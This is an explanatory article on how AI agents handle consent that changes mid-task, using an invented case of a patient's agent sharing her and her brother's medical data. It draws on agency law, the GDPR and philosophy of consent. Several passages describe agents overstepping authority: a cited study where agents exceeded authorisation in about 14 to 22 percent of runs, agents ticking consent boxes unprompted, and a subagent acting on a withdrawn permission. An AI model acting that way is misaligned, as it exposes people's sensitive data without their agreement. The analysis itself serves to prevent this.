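# How AI agents should track and respect consent that changes during a task

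## What does it mean for consent to change while an AI agent is working?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps on someone's behalf. People use agents to book dinner tables, plan trips and sort crowded inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). These tasks depend on personal information, so the person who assigns one also agrees, usually at the start, to let the agent read or use certain things. What the agent may do can change during the task, which may last hours. The person may have second thoughts, the agent may reach a use that the original agreement didn't cover, or the task may turn out to involve the data of somebody else, who also has a say.

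An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A third party is anyone else whose data, property or interests the task touches.

### How an agent works through a task

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal and which tools to use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs something from a person.

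A language model only produces text, so it acts through the software around it. That software gives the model descriptions of the available tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a database. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The software carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses when it writes its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, send or otherwise act on information. By that definition, opening a letter and emailing it to a stranger are both tool calls that need someone's permission, though their consequences differ a good deal.

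In Anthropic's example, an agent files an employee's receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. Then the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it stops and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The employee hadn't mentioned the shared drive when she handed over the receipts, and had no reason to, because the need for that permission arose only when the system flagged the charge partway through the task.

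Some limits on what an agent may do are settings. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so the agent can read a calendar freely while the user keeps control of invitations. Other limits are instructions in plain language, such as "never submit an expense without my confirmation." An instruction like this, which applies for the rest of the task, is called a standing instruction.

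### Where an agent holds what people told it

At each step, the software gives the model a text to work from, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier tool calls. This working record must fit in the agent's context window, which has a fixed size measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If a person types "use my letters for this purpose only", that sentence becomes one line in the record, among web pages, attachments and error messages.

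Long tasks outgrow an agent's context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes techniques for handling this in tasks that last from tens of minutes to several hours. One is compaction, in which the model summarizes a nearly full window and the agent continues in a new window that starts with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool outputs, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A milder form of compaction only clears old tool results. Even this can remove the record of someone's consent, if they gave it in an email that the agent read through a tool.

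Agents can also keep long-term memory by storing notes outside the working record and retrieving them later. An agent that Anthropic set to play a Pokémon game kept running tallies this way over thousands of moves, and reread its notes after each reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments also carry over between sessions, and that any of them can shape or authorise a later action. An agent that resets after every task does not keep its old permissions, but a persistent agent can act in June on the basis of a permission it stored in March.

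The main agent may also hand part of the task to a subagent, which starts with a clean working record and a brief. Unless the subagent looks further, it has only the brief's information about who agreed to what. The main agent sees only a summary of the subagent's work. The subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens, but by Anthropic's figures that summary is often only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

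### A second medical opinion, from 10:00 to 10:40

The examples throughout come from one invented case. Maya has had treatment at a hospital and asks her agent to arrange a second opinion. Her brother Tom has had a genetic test, and his result may help a doctor judge whether her condition runs in the family.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Maya lets the agent use her hospital letters, for the second opinion only. |
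| 10:05 | Tom agrees to the use of his genetic test result. |
| 10:20 | The agent sends the file, which holds the letters and Tom's result, to clinic A. |
| 10:30 | Tom withdraws. |
| 10:31 | A subagent is about to send the same file to clinic B. |
| 10:40 | An insurer asks for the letters. |

Maya is the principal and Tom is a third party. By 10:31, the agent is about to do something Tom no longer agrees to, and nine minutes later it faces a request that Maya's agreement never covered. Both problems arise even though nobody is malicious and nothing has malfunctioned.

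### Consent, permission and credential

Everyday speech runs these three together, and so does a good deal of software.

When a person consents to an act, their agreement makes it permissible where it would otherwise wrong them or exceed what the agent may do. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a borrowed car. If you agree to lend me your car, you temporarily waive your right that I leave it alone, so I don't wrong you by driving it away. Consent removes only the owner's objection, so taking the car might still be a bad thing to do, for instance if your family badly needs it that week.

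*Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists what determines the set of permitted actions as a separate question from whether someone has consented at all. For an agent, that set depends on the scope of the permission, meaning the acts, data, purposes, recipients and period it covers. Maya was clear about the data (her hospital letters) and the purpose (a second opinion), but she named no clinics and set no end time. People who delegate open-ended tasks will often leave such gaps, and it is tempting to interpret the permission broadly to fill them. *Agentic AI*, a 2026 report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, lists among the new risks that organisations will define purposes too broadly in order to accommodate general-purpose agents.

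A permission is what someone's consent allows the agent to do, including any limits. It can depend on more than one person's consent. For example, sending Maya's file to a clinic requires consent from two people.

A credential is the technical means of access, such as a password or a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another site. She could give the service her password, but then it could reach everything in her account, and she could not shut it out without changing the password for everyone else who had it. Under the standard, she approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The standard also provides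 for refresh tokens, which a program can use to get a new access token from the server when the old one expires, without the owner being asked again.

A token records that someone approved something at some point. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.

Any one of the three can end while the others continue. Suppose the hospital's website gave the agent a token that expires at 10:15. Maya still agrees and the agent may still use her letters, but it can't fetch more until it gets a new token. At 10:30, Tom's consent ends, but every credential still works. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes the same problem inside companies, where an agent's access key can stay valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind it. Harry Varatharasan of the identity-checking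 firm ComplyCube told the magazine that the credentials and the identity may be genuine in such a case, "but the authority is stale".

A permission can also end while a consent behind it remains in place. At 10:31 Maya hasn't changed her mind, but the agent may no longer send the complete file because one of the two consents it required has ended. In other cases, the permission survives the loss of a consent. If either holder of a joint bank account may approve a payment alone and both have approved it, one can withdraw and the other's approval still authorizes the payment.

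### Stale permissions

A permission is stale if the agent still relies on it after someone has withdrawn it, it has expired, or it has stopped fitting the facts. Tom's is stale at 10:31 because he withdrew it. If Maya had told the agent at 10:00 that it could use her letters for half an hour, her permission would also be stale by 10:31. Maya might also approve clinic B because it has no connection with her hospital. If the hospital then bought the clinic, her approval would be stale even though she never withdrew it.

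In all these cases, the agent's records don't match the current situation. Tom's agreement reads the same in the working record after 10:30 as it did before, so the wording doesn't show that it has lapsed.

Renzo's account helps explain why this matters even when everyone means well. Consent serves the person who receives it as well as the person who gives it, because to avoid doing wrong, the recipient needs to know which duties still hold. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes there is consent can violate the other person's rights without any ill intent. When an agent acts on a stale permission, that risk falls on the people behind the agent, Maya and perhaps the company that runs the service, even if neither knows it is happening.

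### Three ways in which consent changes

*Withdrawal* occurs when the person who gave a permission ends it, as Tom does at 10:30. In technical systems, the usual term is revocation. A withdrawal happens at a definite time and normally produces a sign, such as a message or a changed setting. The difficulty is getting that sign to whatever part of the system is about to act.

*Consent limited to one use.* At 10:40, Maya has sent no message and has not changed her mind. The agent has the letters and could quickly attach them, but at 10:00 she agreed to the second opinion only, so the insurer's request falls outside her consent. "One use" can mean one purpose or one act. Clinic B is a second recipient but serves the same purpose, so Maya's words seem to cover it. If she had told the agent to send the letters once, her consent would not cover Clinic B.

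An agent can also exceed the limits of consent by combining two actions that it is allowed to take separately. ITPro gives the example of an agent with permission to read customer records in one system and write to a marketing platform. If the agent moves a customer's data from the first to the second, it uses the data in a way that nobody explicitly agreed to.

A third party may give or refuse consent partway through a task. Before 10:05 the agent could use Maya's letters but not her brother Tom's test result. Tom's agreement let it use the result too. Had he refused, the agent would have had to continue without the result or go back to Maya. Such changes are hard to plan for, since an agent may discover only after reading the letters that a relative's data would be useful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop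 of thirty experts, adds the case of bystanders, who are affected by an agent's actions although they have never dealt with it. Their case is harder than Tom's because he was asked and could answer.

The categories overlap. The event at 10:30 is both a withdrawal and a change of mind by a third party, someone the agent does not work for.

### Why many steps are harder than one

Jenkins and colleagues contrast agents with the older pattern, in which a person consents to an action, the action follows and the consent has served its purpose. If Maya had asked a program to send one letter to one clinic, only a second or two would have passed in which anything could change. Her actual request leaves half an hour between her agreement and the message to clinic B. Santos-Grueiro (2026) observes in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that an agent often acts on an approval it saw earlier, and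 that the authority behind that approval can change while the agent plans or delegates. Some products lengthen the interval by design. Claude Code has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start instead of each action, because people tend to stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

Delegation makes this harder. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers through which authority passes: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents, and the tool that carries out the action. At each handover, some person or program has to restate what the user allowed, and the restatement can be too broad, incomplete or out of date. If the main agent briefed the clinic B subagent before 10:30, its brief may well include Tom's agreement but cannot include his withdrawal. Jenkins and colleagues describe this possibility, in which a user revokes consent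 midway and another agent keeps acting as though it were still in effect.

Agents also take more steps than anyone had in mind. In ITPro's example, a manager asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent picks an analysis, writes database queries and perhaps pulls in outside market data, though the manager approved the question and hardly each of those steps.

Copies of personal data also accumulate as an agent works. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a provider the user's address while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address, so a failed step can disclose as much as a successful one. In Maya's case, the step at 10:20 succeeded, so clinic A already has Tom's test result by the time he changes his mind. The result is also in the file itself, probably in the main agent's working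 record, and perhaps in its notes and in whatever it passed to the subagent, but Tom's message arrives in only one place.

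## What ends a permission, and when does the ending take effect?

Tom ended his permission by withdrawing it, which is the most visible way to end one. A permission can also expire at a time someone named in advance, but often nobody names one. In Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, a man asks for a kiss, gets an eager yes, then goes on holiday for a week and comes back expecting the kiss. The yes had no end date, but few people would think it still held. It is harder to say whether it would still hold if he had left for a forty-minute bicycle ride, which Manson also asks about.

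A permission also ends when its purpose is complete. Once Maya has her second opinion, the agent's permission to use her letters ends, even if she never says so. A change in the facts can also end a permission, for example if Maya chose a clinic because it was independent of her hospital and the hospital then buys it.

Finally, the giver may lose the power to give permission. Manson imagines two people who jointly own something that either may sell. One agrees to lend it to a friend, unaware that the other has already sold it. Her consent is sincere, but it has no effect because she no longer owns it. People also lose this power when they die or can no longer make decisions.

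When a permission ends without anyone sending a withdrawal, the agent has to infer this from the time, the state of the task or outside information.

### What counts as changing one's mind

When a withdrawal takes effect depends partly on what consent is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* distinguishes consent as a state of mind from consent as behaviour. Medicine requires some outward sign, which may be a signature or just a patient's failure to protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. But the patient must also understand and choose freely, so the entry suggests that combining the two senses may fit medical practice best.

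Suppose Tom regretted his agreement at 10:25 and spent five minutes finding the words to say so. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. On this view, Tom's consent ended at 10:25. An agent that sent his test result at 10:27 would have wronged him, though it would be hard to blame anyone, since Alexander allows that signs affect culpability. If consent is a communication, Tom still consented at 10:27 because he hadn't yet told anyone he had changed his mind. In *Consent as an act of commitment*, Goodin (2024) treats consent as a pair of acts, one internal and one external, which leaves it unclear whether undoing the internal act alone would end consent.

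The dispute makes little difference to what the agent should do at 10:27, since it cannot observe Tom's regret, but it does affect how the agent should be designed. If Alexander is right, the agent may wrong Tom for as long as he is writing his message, so a quick way to say stop has moral value.

Those who think consent requires communication also disagree about whether the other person must understand it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, describes a "successful communication" view, on which consent exists only if the recipient grasps it. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, holds that behaviour expressing the giver's will is enough. Both views are about giving consent. If they also apply to withdrawing it, an unread message withdrawing consent leaves the consent in place on the successful communication view and ends it on Dougherty's. Dougherty's answer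 seems better here, because otherwise an agent could prolong its own permission by not reading its messages.

An ambiguous message is harder to judge. Suppose Maya types "hold on" at 10:29, while the subagent is preparing the file for clinic B. She may have gone to answer the door, or she may have decided against the whole idea. On the mental view, whether she has withdrawn permission depends on what she had in mind. On the successful communication view, she has withdrawn it only if the agent understands her to be withdrawing it. Dougherty would look at the evidence, including what the agent could learn by asking her. Whichever she meant, she doesn't want the file sent right now, so the agent should stop. The views differ over whether it may start again after ten minutes of silence.

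Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for revoking it low, because acting on someone without consent wrongs them, while holding back usually doesn't. This gives the agent a reason to keep waiting, although Sun's argument concerns serious interventions on the body. The asymmetry is weaker in Maya's case because she might lose an appointment by waiting, but she can book another one more easily than she can take back her file once a clinic has it.

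### How far a permission reaches when the words run out

Maya couldn't have mentioned every step her agent might take. Manson compares consent to a request for five red apples, which excludes green apples but doesn't specify which red ones. Someone who gives tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research, can consent to studies that no one has planned yet, but that consent doesn't let the biobank pass the data to the police or to insurers. Maya's consent likewise leaves the choice of clinic open but excludes the insurer.

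Woodard recounts a case against letting the giver's intentions set these limits. You invite a friend to your summer house and say "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may still bring it, even if you privately wanted no Labradors, because what you said counts for more than what you thought. Dougherty therefore proposes a Due Diligence Principle, under which an act falls within the consent if the reliable evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it. The evidence includes conventions, context and whatever the recipient had a duty to find out. How much support is sufficient depends on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

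American agency law, which governs people who act for others, produces similar results. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which summarizes that law. Kleinberger (2011) notes that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, so the rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws the analogy because an AI agent's instructions, like a human agent's, are bound to be incomplete, so it must interpret them.

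Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, a driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol, but a reasonable person wouldn't think the job included selling the driver's home.

In a Nebraska case included in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), Frank Koricic took his elderly mother to a nursing home and, with her agreement, handled the admission papers while she stayed in her room. The papers included an agreement, marked as optional, to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The appeal court held that Frank had authority to sign what the home required for admission but not the optional agreement, which gave up his mother's right to a jury trial. AI agents will often face similar choices.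 If clinic B's upload form has an optional box allowing researchers to reuse the letters, Maya's agent may upload them but should leave the box empty.

### Notice, and the message read too late

In the Restatement, the legal counterpart of a permission is "actual authority". Under section 2.01, an agent has it only if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act this way. Under section 2.02, the scope of that authority depends on the agent's understanding "when the agent determines how to act". People often decide and act at nearly the same time, but an AI agent may settle its plan at 10:05 and carry it out at 10:31. Section 2.01 requires it to still reasonably believe at 10:31 that the principal wants the action. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, an agent lacks authority if it didn't believe the grant covered the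 act or couldn't reasonably have believed it.

Sections 3.06 to 3.11 deal with endings. Applied to Maya as principal, the main rules are these:

| What happens | When the agent's actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| Maya revokes it | When the agent has notice |
| The agreed period runs out | At the agreed point |
| Circumstances change | When the agent should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree |
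| Maya loses the capacity to decide | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found she lacks capacity |
| Maya dies | When the agent has notice of her death |

Completion of the purpose has no separate section and would normally come under agreement or changed circumstances. The rule on changed circumstances is the strictest for the agent, because it can end the agent's authority without anyone telling the agent. The capacity rule is more lenient. The agent's authority would not end if Maya were sedated for a few hours, and she can sign a document that keeps it in force even if she permanently loses capacity.

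Suppose Maya also changes her mind about clinic B. At 10:30 she writes "leave clinic B out", and the message reaches the agent's inbox within a second. The subagent sends the file at 10:31. The main agent opens the message at 10:33. On Dougherty's view, her consent ended at 10:30. Under section 3.10, the answer depends on whether the agent had notice by 10:31.

In commercial law, a notice can count as received before anyone reads it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, as published by the New York State Senate, a person receives a notice when it comes to their attention or when someone properly delivers it to a place the recipient has presented as a place for such messages. For an organisation, a notice counts in a transaction from the time it would have reached the individual in charge if the organisation had exercised due diligence, which means keeping reasonable routines for passing on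 significant information.

If the main agent and its subagent are like an organisation, Maya's withdrawal took effect once a reasonable routine would have delivered it to the subagent. In an office, nobody could be blamed for taking a minute to pass on a message. Software can forward one almost at once, so by this analogy the authority had ended before 10:31, even though no part of the system had read her message. If a network failure had held up her message until 10:32, the authority would still have been in force at 10:31, because no routine could have delivered the message by then.

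Even after actual authority ends, the clinic may be entitled to rely on the agent under what the Restatement calls "apparent authority". This arises when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Under section 3.11, it lasts until that belief stops being reasonable. If Maya had told clinic B that her agent would make the arrangements, and the agent booked an appointment at 10:32, she might owe the clinic a cancellation fee. The agent would still have breached its duty, since section 8.09 confines agents to their actual authority.

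AI agents are likely to make such cases common. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols cannot establish whether anyone validly granted an agent its legal authority. A clinic therefore has no easy way to find out that Maya has changed her mind.

### Can someone give up the right to change their mind?

People can normally take back consent at will, but not a promise. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why the two differ. In his example, Bethany lets a neighbour cross her lawn, then withdraws her permission because she wrongly thinks he stole her garden gnome. The neighbour still has to keep off the lawn, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say he could have crossed.

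Dougherty argues that an appeal to autonomy doesn't explain this, because acting on Bethany's earlier decision would also let her run her own life. The explanation is that people are better served when they can revoke consent. If first consent were final, others could still act on a careless yes long after the person had learned more or come to want something else. It would also produce more mistakes, because settling a dispute about what someone said last week depends on memory, while asking whether they consent now is usually easy.

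Other people's reliance is the best reason for exceptions to the right to withdraw permission. A landlord cannot evict a tenant on a whim, because the tenant has arranged their life around the lease and the landlord loses little by honouring it. The Restatement likewise makes some powers irrevocable when the principal grants them to protect someone else's interest, such as to secure a debt. By Dougherty's test, neither Maya nor Tom has given up the right to withdraw. Clinic B may have set aside an hour, which could justify a fee, but it has relied little on the permission, and Tom would lose a lot if the clinic kept his genetic result.

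Advance commitments pose a different problem, because people sometimes want protection from their own later wishes. Sun discusses Jessica, who was about to swing into a canyon on a rope and had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her. Her consent was valid until she revoked it, but she couldn't know beforehand how the edge would feel, and she had no authority to stop her later self from protecting her own body. Later gratitude doesn't make up for missing consent either. A surgeon who gives a patient an unrequested nose job wrongs him, even if the surgeon correctly predicts that he will love it.

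Dougherty is less strict about someone in distress. If the Sirens' song drove Odysseus mad, his sailors could ignore his pleas to untie him. But if the song only gave him new priorities and he stated them calmly, Dougherty thinks the sailors would have to let him go. An audience at a philosophy conference disagreed by 27 votes to 10, so intuition doesn't settle the matter.

Maya might tell her agent at 10:00 to carry on even if she panics and tries to cancel. Sun's argument wouldn't rule this out, since she limits it to consent over the body and accepts that consent over property, as in a gift, can be irrevocable. Under section 3.10 in agency law, however, a principal can revoke "notwithstanding any agreement" with the agent, unless the power protects someone else's interest, and Maya's agent has no interest of its own to protect. If she wants to bind herself, she can promise Tom that she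 will go through with it. The promise gives her a reason not to cancel, but it doesn't let the agent overrule her if she does.

### When the agent could have looked

Sections 3.06 to 3.11 largely leave it to the principal to tell the agent about a change of mind, and none requires the agent to check for one before each act. That makes sense for a buyer in a distant port, who can't practically write home before every purchase, but less sense for Maya's agent, which can read its inbox in less than a second.

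The test in agency law is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe. An AI agent that can check whether consent still stands with almost no effort has less reason to assume that it does. Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle supports this conclusion, since it counts evidence that the recipient had a duty to acquire. If an agent sends a medical file to a new clinic based on a half-hour-old instruction, with a message from Maya still unread, it may sincerely think she still agrees, but that belief isn't reasonable.

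Woodard objects that Dougherty's principle demands too much because it requires weighing conventions, history, personality, the stakes and the effort of finding out. An agent that weighed all this before each of several hundred steps would be of little use. But reading messages that have already arrived takes none of Maya's time, while a question interrupts her, so an agent should read far more often than it asks. How recent a check needs to be also depends on the stakes. The agent can rely on one made a few minutes earlier to open another of the letters Maya has already shared, but it should check again before sending them to someone new.

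In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues gave agents 286 tasks with a simulated principal who answered only when contacted. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This gap doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because more cautious agents may ask more. The study also measured overstepping in general, not missed withdrawals. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Similarly, Maya's agent could not learn what she wrote at 10:30 by thinking more about her 10:00 instruction.

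An agent that checks for a withdrawal can still be wrong about whether the person consents. If it checks at 10:31, finds nothing and sends the file, it has acted with authority under section 2.01, even if Maya is typing her withdrawal at that moment.

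## What does data-protection law require when consent is withdrawn or the use changes?

Under agency law, Maya's agent owes its duties to Maya, so those rules give Tom little protection. Data-protection law protects him directly by giving rights to people whose personal data others handle. The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, in which "processing" means almost anything one can do with data, including storing, sending and deleting it. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how the processing happens. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.

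Suppose a company runs Maya's agent as a service and is the controller. Whether it would be the controller is open to argument, but assuming so makes the duties easier to follow.

### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The person must know at least who the controller is and what the data is for. Under Article 7(1), the controller must be able to prove that the person consented. If Tom agreed in an email that the agent's software has since cleared to save space, the company may be unable to prove that he did.

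Maya's letters and Tom's test result need more than ordinary consent. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health and genetic data unless an exception applies, and the most likely one here is explicit consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that this means an express statement. In one of its examples, which is close to Maya's case, a cosmetic surgery clinic wants to send a patient's record to an outside expert for a second opinion, and asks for an electronic signature because the information is so sensitive. An email can also be enough, so Tom's consent would probably be valid if he wrote that the agent could send his result to clinics for Maya's second opinion. A thumbs-up under a long message would be much weaker evidence.

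Agents can also click "I agree" themselves, which creates a new problem. The Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent might give consents or enter into contracts in a user's name by mistake, because of an attack or to get access to a service. It advises organisations not to let agents give consent automatically without some control. If clinic B's website asks whether Maya agrees to share her data and the agent ticks the box unprompted, it is hard to find any affirmative action by her.

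### Tom's withdrawal at 10:30

Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In an example from the *Guidelines 05/2020*, a music festival's ticket seller takes consent online with a click but makes customers phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. This breaks the rule, even though the call is free. Tom agreed by answering a message, so he must be able to withdraw by sending one. The company would break the rule if the agent had asked him from an address where replies go unread.

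Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so sending the file to clinic A at 10:20 was lawful. But at 10:31 the company no longer has Tom's consent to send his result to clinic B. The subagent can still send Maya's letters, as long as they don't contain his result.

Unlike the Restatement, Article 7(3) doesn't make a withdrawal depend on notice, and the GDPR doesn't say exactly when a withdrawal takes effect. But once Tom's message reaches the address the company gave him, it has reached the controller, and the company can hardly argue that one part of its software hadn't passed the message to another. A short delay might still affect the penalty, because Article 83 requires regulators to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when setting a fine.

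The company also can't keep using the result by claiming it never needed Tom's consent. The GDPR allows processing on several grounds besides consent, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. But according to the *Guidelines 05/2020*, a controller has to choose its ground before it collects the data and can't switch to another when consent fails. It would be unfair to tell people they have a choice and then keep processing their data after they withdraw consent.

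The guidelines set no general expiry date for consent. How long it lasts depends on the context, what the person agreed to and what they would expect. It stops being valid if the processing changes considerably. As in agency law, an agent can therefore lose its legal basis for processing the data without being notified.

### The insurer's request at 10:40

The insurer's request involves no withdrawal, so Article 5(1)(b) applies instead. It requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Maya specified one purpose, the second opinion.

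Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and on these factors the insurer's purpose is not. The first factor is any link between the two purposes. The insurer's request concerns the same illness, but deciding on a claim is a different activity from deciding on treatment. Another factor is the context in which the controller obtained the data. Maya handed over the letters to get medical advice. The sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for her also count. The letters contain health data, and the insurer might refuse a claim or raise her premium. Safeguards such as encryption could help, but encryption in transit wouldn't stop the insurer from reading the letters.

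Starting from her consent leads to the same result. *Guidelines 05/2020* gives the example of a cable television company that has its subscribers' consent to use their viewing data to suggest films. The company needs new consent to let other firms target advertising at them. A controller can sometimes rely on another ground for a new purpose, but it has fewer options with health data. The guidelines note that Article 9 has no exception for processing that is necessary to perform a contract. So even if Maya's policy obliges her to supply medical evidence to the insurer, the agent needs her explicit consent unless another exception applies.

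The agent should therefore hold the letters back and ask Maya for permission to send them, telling her which insurer is asking, which letters the insurer wants and what reason it gives. She may well say yes, since she might want the claim paid.

Other transfers to insurers can be lawful. The AEPD describes a health facility whose agent automatically sends an insurer data about medical expenses under an insurance contract. Both organisations are controllers, and the authority advises analysing their relationship as if no agent were involved. If Maya's insurer wrote to the hospital, the hospital would have to look at its own legal ground and couldn't rely on what she told her agent.

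The UK's ICO warns against purposes as broad as "manage my health affairs", which companies might ask users to consent to at the start to avoid such questions. The phrase is hardly specific under Article 4(11), since it could cover anything from booking an eye test to sharing a psychiatric record. The ICO also warns that agents may use or infer sensitive data unintentionally. An agent with permission only to read Maya's calendar could infer her illness from the names of the departments she visits.

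A new purpose can also arise inside the company. The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to answer later ones better. The company should ask whether the agent needs the earlier customers' personal data for this, and whether it may use that data to serve someone else. If Maya's agent kept her letters to help arrange other patients' appointments, the same questions would arise even though the letters never left its memory.

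### Erasure and telling recipients

Under Article 17(1)(b), the company must erase Tom's result "without undue delay" if he withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies. This duty covers every copy inside the agent's system. Summaries and conclusions drawn from the result are harder to remove, partly for technical reasons.

Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of Tom's data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Tom asks, the company must also tell him who the recipients are. Sending one message to clinic A is hardly disproportionate, but the agent can do this only if it has kept a record of what it sent and to whom.

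Clinic A won't necessarily have to delete the result. If it relies on Tom's consent, it has lost its legal ground too, but it may instead rely on Article 9's exception for medical diagnosis and care, or on a law that requires it to keep records. The laboratory that did Tom's test is also unlikely to depend on what he told Maya's agent, so it can keep its original. Tom has withdrawn only his consent to the use of the result for Maya's second opinion.

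### The Proximus judgment

In *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, an automatic update undid a customer's withdrawal of consent. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories using lists from other phone companies, and passed the details to another directory publisher. On 13 January 2019, a customer of Telenet, one of those phone companies, asked Proximus to keep him out of its directories and those of other publishers. Proximus changed his status in its database to confidential.

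On 31 January, Telenet sent a routine update that didn't mark the man's details as confidential. Proximus's system processed it automatically and put his details back in the directories. He found out in August and complained to the Belgian regulator, which fined Proximus €20,000. Proximus appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions about the law to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held that a request to be removed from a directory can count as a request for erasure. Proximus also had to tell Telenet that the man had withdrawn his consent, so that the next list would leave him out. It had to tell the companies to which it had sent his details as well, and they had to tell any companies they had supplied in turn. Where several controllers rely on one consent for the same purpose, the person only needs to contact one of them. Otherwise, someone who consented once might have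 to contact every company separately to withdraw, which would make withdrawing harder than consenting.

Tom's consent could work the same way. If clinic A relies on it too, he can withdraw by writing to the clinic, which must then tell the company behind Maya's agent. An agent that only watches for messages from Maya and Tom could miss the withdrawal. The court also described all the companies' processing as having no legal ground after the withdrawal, without considering whether each company knew about it. On that wording, an agent could process data unlawfully before it learns that consent was withdrawn.

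The agent could also do something very similar to the routine update. Suppose it deletes Tom's result at 10:32 and rebuilds the file ten minutes later from a family folder that still contains the result. The result would be back, although nobody had decided to restore it. So besides deleting the data, the agent needs to keep a lasting record of the withdrawal that a later import can't overwrite, and whoever maintains the folder needs to know about the withdrawal.

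The judgment is less clear about whether Tom's consent ever covered clinic B. The court held that the customer had consented to the purpose of publication in a directory, so he didn't need to know every publisher's identity when he consented. The earlier *Guidelines 05/2020* are stricter and advise naming every organisation that will rely on a consent. The court was also applying a special directive on electronic communications to phone numbers, which people often want others to find, so extending its reasoning to a genetic test would be risky. The agent should name the clinics when it asks Tom for consent.

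### When the GDPR may not apply to the agent's user

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Maya is arranging her own medical care, so she probably has no duties to Tom under the GDPR, even though she chose to use his result. Under recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal activities as controllers or processors.

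This leaves the company's role uncertain. If the company only carries out Maya's instructions, it resembles a processor, but a processor normally acts for a controller, and Maya is exempt. If it decides what the agent remembers, how long it keeps the data and which outside services it uses, it looks more like a controller, at least for those decisions. The ICO lists the difficulty of assigning these roles among the new risks of agents.

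The AEPD's guidance leaves domestic use aside, so it does not settle the matter. When an organisation uses a complete agent supplied by another firm, the guidance treats that firm as the organisation's processor. The organisation must also watch for suppliers that use the data for their own purposes, such as retraining a model. A hospital that deployed an agent to arrange second opinions would therefore have clearer duties to Tom than Maya has, even if the agent did the same things.

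For consumer agents, the strongest argument for treating the company as a controller is that Maya can tell the agent to forget Tom's result, but only the company can make sure that its logs and stored notes no longer contain it. If neither Maya nor the company were responsible, Tom would have a right to withdraw his consent, but nobody would have to act on the withdrawal.

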